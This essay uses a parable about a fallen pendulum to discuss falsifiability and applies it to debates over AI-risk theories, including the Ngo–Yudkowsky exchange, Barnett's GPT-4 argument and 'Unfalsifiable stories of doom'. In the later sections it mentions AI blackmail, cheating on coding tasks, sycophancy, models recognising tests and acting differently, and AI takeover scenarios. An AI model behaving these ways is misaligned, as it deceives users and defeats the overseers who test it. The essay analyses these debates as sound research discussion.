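The disclaimer is useful only if people can tell what it covers, and the professor admits that nobody lists every assumption, because "that rabbit hole runs pretty deep". A reader of Part 1 defended the professor by arguing that a theory always has the form "given these premises, I expect these outcomes", so an experiment that violates a premise gives almost no evidence about the theory. This agrees with the table above, where the theory returns to 0.60 once the video shows that the supports failed. But the reader then imagined the students complaining that nobody had told them the pivot mustn't move, and that the professor could invent a new premise after every failure. A full list of premises would have to include that the universe won't explode during the experiment, and the reader wasn't sure how to answer the students.

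Another reader answered that the professor had given the class a derivation as well as a number. The derivation openly left out air resistance, and its diagrams showed a stationary hook. This committed the professor in advance to what could count against the theory. This is a good answer for the pendulum. Anyone can see that the derivation assumes a fixed pivot and that the mass cancels, so as long as the supports hold, the professor can't blame a wrong period on a heavy weight.

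The same reader expects pseudoscientific theories to come with vague explanations, because vagueness lets their defenders blame real failures on assumptions that "didn't apply". In the Bayesian example, this would be like a video that shows the supports failing regardless of what actually happened, so the class would learn nothing from watching it. Another reader gave the example of someone with a crackpot medical treatment who makes an excuse whenever a patient fails to improve and announces "see it works!" whenever one does. To be consistent, that person would also have to ask whether the patients who recovered had met the treatment's conditions.

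A commenter on Part 2 thinks the students are being too literal. The commenter says any normal student, if asked before the experiment, would agree that a measurement wouldn't prove much if the stand fell over. The professor was therefore relying on an assumption that was already there, not making one up in hindsight. But the commenter worries that a student could pretend not to have understood the assumption, and nobody could prove otherwise. Someone replied with the suggestion of asking students elsewhere who haven't heard about the experiment.

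This could work, but the wording of the question about the stand reveals the answer. It would be better to give those students a list of possible accidents and ask which would excuse a wrong period. The list might include a falling stand, a string longer than the class had measured, a weight of a different colour, and a weight twice as heavy on a firm stand. If students excused only the first two, that would show that the theory determined which accidents count as excuses before the result was known. If they excused all four, the professor's critics would have a point.

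Other commenters on Part 2 disagree about how much to demand of people with theories. One wants a culture that rejects "theory-gurus" and expects theorists to state their gears openly, so that bullies can't pretend to have a sophisticated model and use it to explain away any failed prediction. Another calls this "unrealistic and thoroughly unworkable". This commenter argues that people aren't directly aware of the models they think with, and that a subject like psychology has too many gears to identify, so many come to light only when someone disputes them. On this view, theorists could instead prove themselves by giving examples of a causal mechanism that rival views neglect, or by showing practical success, as a student of crowd psychology might by becoming an effective propagandist.

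The examples would help, because rivals could then try to explain the same mechanism. Practical success is weaker evidence, since a gifted propagandist may have a poor theory of why propaganda works. It also doesn't show whether a particular excuse for a failure is sound. According to a third comment, which takes a middle position, it is hard to foresee which gears will matter but easier to list a number of them when asked, and people can build up a library of them over time. That seems about right for the professor, who didn't think of the stand but could have explained the diagram to anyone who asked. But a theorist who names a gear only after a failure should have to use it in the next prediction.

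### Betting on the revised theory

In a comment on Part 1, a reader named Garrett turns that requirement into a bet. He joins the class as an apparent troll who insists that Newton must be right because it says so in the textbook. The students offer him a bet on the next trial. He agrees on condition that they tape the pendulum down, but they refuse because a universal theory of physics should predict when things fall over. Garrett accepts this and announces an improved theory that can. He then haggles the odds from 1:1 to 1:3 in his favour, and three experiments later a student regrets having used the Jeffreys prior.

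The odds in the joke follow from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point for estimating an unknown success rate. With this prior, after s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + ½) ÷ (n + 1). The students have seen one trial and no successes, so the probability is 0.25 and the fair odds are 1:3. By the same rule, they would give Garrett less than an 8 percent chance of winning three times in a row. The students counted only hits and misses, as though nothing else were known about the theory. Garrett had worked through the mathematics of the stand with the professor's help, so he had good reason to expect better.

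The bet answers the complaint about hindsight because Garrett has to predict the next result before anyone sees it. He may use everything he learned from the fall, but he can no longer excuse a wrong prediction by saying that the stand tipped over. The bet tests Garrett's use of the theory as well as the theory itself, so if he had lost, the students would still have had to find out whether Newton was wrong or Garrett had miscalculated.

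## The same dispute about predictions in AI alignment

Wentworth doesn't draw a lesson about AI in either part of *The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum*, or say that he had AI in mind, but he had first described the fallback prediction in a 2021 debate about theories of AI risk. When the parable appeared, people on LessWrong were already arguing over whether language models had refuted those theories. A comment of 3 May 2024 on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a LessWrong post about the strange inputs that fool neural networks, also links to Part 2.

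### A prediction about bacteria

The 2021 debate took place under *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*, a written conversation between two people who work on AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped LessWrong, expects an AI that can solve hard enough problems to plan roughly as expected utility theory describes. In that theory an agent gives every possible outcome a value and picks the action with the highest total:

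expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action × value of the outcome).

Yudkowsky thinks this makes powerful AI dangerous, because an AI that plans well towards almost any goal has reason to remove obstacles, including people.

Richard Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky gave the mundane examples that people want some things more than others and that, if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, that person will look for another. Ngo replied that everyone knew this already, and that clever people have often overestimated how well old data supported an elegant theory. He found it strange that a theory behind such strong claims about the untestable future helped so little in understanding anything testable now.

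In the comments, someone asked Wentworth for a non-trivial prediction of the theory, and he gave one about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn substance A into B and B into A, because its surroundings sometimes supply too much of one and sometimes too much of the other. Running both reactions at once would waste energy, so Wentworth predicted that the bacterium would suppress one of them. He said he had seen no data on whether this prediction held.

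Utility theory extends this to a network of any size. Wentworth claims that at any moment we can assign a value to each substance in the cell, including ATP, the molecule that carries energy, such that the cell suppresses every reaction that would reduce total value. Suppose turning A into B uses one ATP and turning B into A uses none.

1. The cell should run A → B only if value(B) ≥ value(A) + value(ATP).
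2. It should run B → A only if value(A) ≥ value(B).
3. Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ value(ATP), which is false if energy is worth anything to the cell.

So no choice of values allows both reactions at once. The same addition works for a loop of fifty reactions, where the waste would be much harder to spot.

Wentworth expected occasional exceptions, because cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly to a change, especially in signalling networks. If a bacterium did run the cycle both ways, he would expect biologists to find that it was gaining something useful that the model had left out. A commenter objected that this sounded as though a false prediction would leave the theory untouched, and asked which part of it could fail. Wentworth answered that this expectation was falsifiable too, and that if biologists examined the anomaly and found nothing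 new going on, it would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

Biochemists have long known of such cycles, called futile cycles, and have suggested functions for some of them, such as producing heat. That makes Wentworth's fallback plausible, but it is much harder to refute than the one about the pendulum. A video can show within minutes whether a stand moved, whereas a biologist who finds no use for a cycle can always keep looking, like Lakatos's physicist with his hidden planet. The fallback would be easier to test if Wentworth named the function in advance, for example by predicting that cells engineered to lack the cycle will grow more slowly when their food supply keeps changing.

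Someone who appears to be Ngo replied that the bacteria were a very useful example and asked for more such examples. Even a complete success would show only that natural selection makes cells use resources efficiently. Anyone who applies the result to AI also has to assume that training has a similar effect on neural networks.

### Mathematics and its application

Ngo argued in the comments that most theories that try to unify many fields are too vague even to be wrong, and that advance predictions help him tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. He thought being asked how expected utility theory is wrong about AI was a bit like being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. Fluid dynamics does offer metaphors for the economy, such as flows of money and turbulence.

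Yudkowsky thought Ngo was judging a piece of mathematics by the standards for an empirical theory. He argued that it would have been odd to ask Newton for proof that calculus was powerful, and more useful to ask how he knew that his equations fitted the planets. Ngo replied that calculus clearly applies to planets, but he couldn't yet tell whether Yudkowsky's abstraction was well defined outside a few special cases.

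Both points hold here. Expected utility theory is mathematics, like the formula for the pendulum's period, so a failed prediction can't refute it. But the claim that a particular AI approximates it could be false. Yudkowsky did make a prediction of this sort in the conversation. He expects an AI trained until it solves many novel problems to multiply each outcome's value by its likelihood and use the result to divide limited resources between competing plans. Today's models solve plenty of novel problems, so researchers could start testing this. But Yudkowsky qualified the prediction with "by default, usually, roughly", so they would first have to quantify "roughly".

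One of Yudkowsky's forecasts had already gone wrong. In 2008 he argued with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI would advance, and focused on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design. Developers instead got powerful systems by using far more computing power. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. He still expected a sufficiently capable AI to improve itself rapidly, but other things had happened first. Ngo pointed out that the forecast had relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant, and that this premise turned a correct argument into an incorrect one. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had since learned to state such premises.

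The two had found their equivalent of the stand that moved. But the physics students also tested F = ma during the fall and found that it held. Nobody in 2021 had watched an AI improve itself in the way Yudkowsky described, so his core argument had been neither refuted nor tested.

### Counting a surprise once

Max H wrote about Bayesian updating in January 2024, partly in response to a story that was becoming popular on LessWrong. The story was that Yudkowsky's models of AI risk were plausible when he proposed them, but language models then developed in ways his theories hadn't predicted. Rival theories had supposedly done better, so any good Bayesian should move away from Yudkowsky's, even if nobody could say exactly how far.

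Max H takes no position on whether the story is true, but complains that people say which way the evidence should shift beliefs without working out how probable it was under each theory. Doing so requires them to imagine in detail a world where Yudkowsky is right, and few of his critics or supporters can do this well.

They may also count the same surprise several times. Suppose one theory implied a 10 percent chance that developers could control a model like GPT-4 by training it on people's ratings of its answers, and a rival theory implied 60 percent. When the method works, the odds shift towards the rival by a factor of 6. Researchers then find that five other techniques for steering the model work too. Anyone who knows about the first success should expect most of these, so suppose the first theory now implies a 90 percent chance for each and the rival 95 percent. Together, the five successes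 raise the factor from 6 to about 8. Someone who treated each one as new evidence as strong as the first would get a factor of 6⁶, or about 47,000.

Max H writes in a footnote that people in this debate often can't agree on how to describe past events, let alone on a theory that explains them. They also disagree about what the old theories predicted.

### What GPT-4 tested

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. The dispute involves three easily confused claims.

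| Claim | Barnett's view | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can predict human judgements | MIRI never doubted it | He never doubted it for a superintelligence |
| People can get a usable, explicit specification of human values | GPT-4 tested this, and it went better than MIRI had expected | This is not the hard part |
| An AI will act on those values | A separate problem, of uncertain difficulty | This is the hard part, and GPT-4's predictions don't test it |

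Barnett's evidence for what MIRI expected comes from MIRI researchers themselves. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone asks a genie to get their mother far away from a burning building, and the genie does so without regard for her safety. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. GPT-4, by contrast, usually does what people mean and gives sensible answers about which outcomes are good. Barnett concluded that developers would soon be able to use a model's answers as an adequate "human value function".

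Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict which answers people would approve of. He said the complexity of wishes mattered instead because the more complicated human values are, the more has to go right when developers try to make them an AI's own preferences. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be a real part of the machine, but the lack of better ones is not what stops people from building it.

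Barnett protested that Yudkowsky had misread him. He had written explicitly that MIRI never expected AIs to fail to understand human values, and his argument concerned the second claim. He later acknowledged adding a paragraph to make this clearer, but said the version Yudkowsky answered already made essentially the same point.

Another commenter summarised Barnett's position as saying that we have found a very short description of human values: call GPT and ask it what's good. Barnett accepted the summary. Someone answered that "dial a random number and ask whoever picks up" is just as short, yet nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while developers could build a language model into the AI itself. These differences make the model more practical to consult, but the AI would still have to act on the model's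 advice.

The professor would ask which assumption failed. One clearly wrong assumption was about the order in which abilities would arrive. Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceding that neither of them had expected AI to handle language this well before it could match people at general science. Barnett also makes a good case that MIRI expected specification to be hard. He quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". GPT-4 made the extraction look easier than that, though the word "safely" leaves some room for argument.

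GPT-4's answers are much weaker evidence about the third claim. Developers trained it to give answers people approve of, so it would probably give such answers whether or not it would act on them when it mattered. Treating the answers as a measurement of its motives is like calculating the forces on the pendulum from its acceleration and then "confirming" F = ma. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* grants that GPT-4's apparent ethics could be fake but finds it more plausible that alignment generalizes naturally, as it might in a person. Barnett counts this as significant evidence but accepts that it doesn't immediately imply that smarter AIs will be easy to align.

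Each side can name a result that would weaken its case. In the 2023 post, Barnett wrote that he didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron, so frequent failures of this kind would count against him. He also offered to bet that such AIs would be able to tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people. A harder test would be to have an AI search for plans that a language model rates highly, then ask people whether the top-rated plans are good. A model that judges ordinary outcomes reliably may misjudge the unusual ones a search finds.

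Yudkowsky's position would be less plausible if an AI kept acting on the values its developers had trained into it, even in very unfamiliar situations, including ones where it could gain power and had good reason to believe nobody was watching. He could object that the AI wasn't yet a superintelligence. For the test to be very informative, he would have to say beforehand how capable an AI must be for its good behaviour to count against his position.

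### The charge of unfalsifiability

Two years after his exchange with Yudkowsky, Barnett and two co-founders of the AI company Mechanize published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect present training methods to produce AIs with alien preferences that will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a theory about present training methods ought to make testable predictions about present models, and that one which applies only to future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee friendly language models and then declared their theory compatible with them.

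The physics students made a similar accusation but gave no examples. Barnett and colleagues give several, and they also dispute a specific part of the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which produced people who like ice cream. The critics respond that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds nothing an organism learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They think training is more like a child's upbringing, which they say usually instils the intended values.

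In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replies point by point to Barnett and colleagues, who had noted that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answers that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would have nothing to gain by trying. If that is right, both theories predicted that such plots would be absent, and their absence hardly favours either theory.

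The two sides also interpret the same misbehaviour differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident as signs of alien drives, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery. Barnett and colleagues call all of them rare and recognisably human. S.K. counters with GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which is hard to explain as a human drive. Both readings are easy to defend because nobody seems to have said in advance which behaviours would count as alien. Either way, the developers presumably wanted none of this behaviour, so training doesn't reliably instil what they intend. Max H's warning also applies here. Two of the six items are a chatbot that became extremely flattering and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. These probably share a cause, so they shouldn't count as independent surprises.

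In an earlier round of the argument, a LessWrong commenter had claimed that falsifiability is symmetric, so if two theories predict the same events until the final catastrophe, neither is falsifiable relative to the other. Someone objected that a theory that allows the sky to be any colour differs from one that predicts a green sky. The same difference can be shown with probabilities. If one theory gave friendly chatbots a 95 percent chance and a vaguer one gave friendly and hostile chatbots 50 percent each, seeing friendly chatbots shifts the odds toward the first theory by a factor of 1.9, which is only a small penalty for vagueness.

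*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another response to the essay, accepts that the arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but says this does not make them wrong. Its author puts the risk at about 10 percent and asks safety researchers for verifiable claims that could raise or lower that estimate.

### Newton had a record

The professor could reasonably blame the stand because Newton's laws had succeeded in a huge number of other cases. Theories of advanced AI have no comparable record of success. Yudkowsky told Ngo that there were only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that he was less certain than he would be about thermodynamics, where he would simply tell people that they couldn't build a perpetual motion machine. His 2023 ball-bearing comparison explains which part of alignment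 he considers hard, but it doesn't justify as much confidence in his theory as we have in physics.

A failed prediction should therefore reduce confidence in a theory of AI more than it would in Newtonian mechanics. In the earlier Bayesian example, a video showing that the supports had held barely changed the view of the student who was almost certain of the theory, but it left the mildly favourable student doubting it. Someone who defends a theory of AI risk by blaming a violated assumption is closer to the mildly favourable student, and has more need to show that the assumption really failed.

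Predictions about alignment are also harder to check. The class could rebuild its pendulum as often as it liked, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers must align a superintelligence on the first try, because a misaligned one could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs will pass through many intermediate levels of power and that developers can find and fix problems along the way, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. How much developers can learn from those intermediate stages depends on the auxiliary assumption that what works for a weaker AI will still work for one that could take over.

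Optimists can point to a longer record, since engineers made cars and planes much safer through repeated testing. But an AI, unlike a car, might recognise a test and behave differently during it. S.K. argues that the best current models probably do recognise tests, so a good result may reveal less about an AI than about a car.
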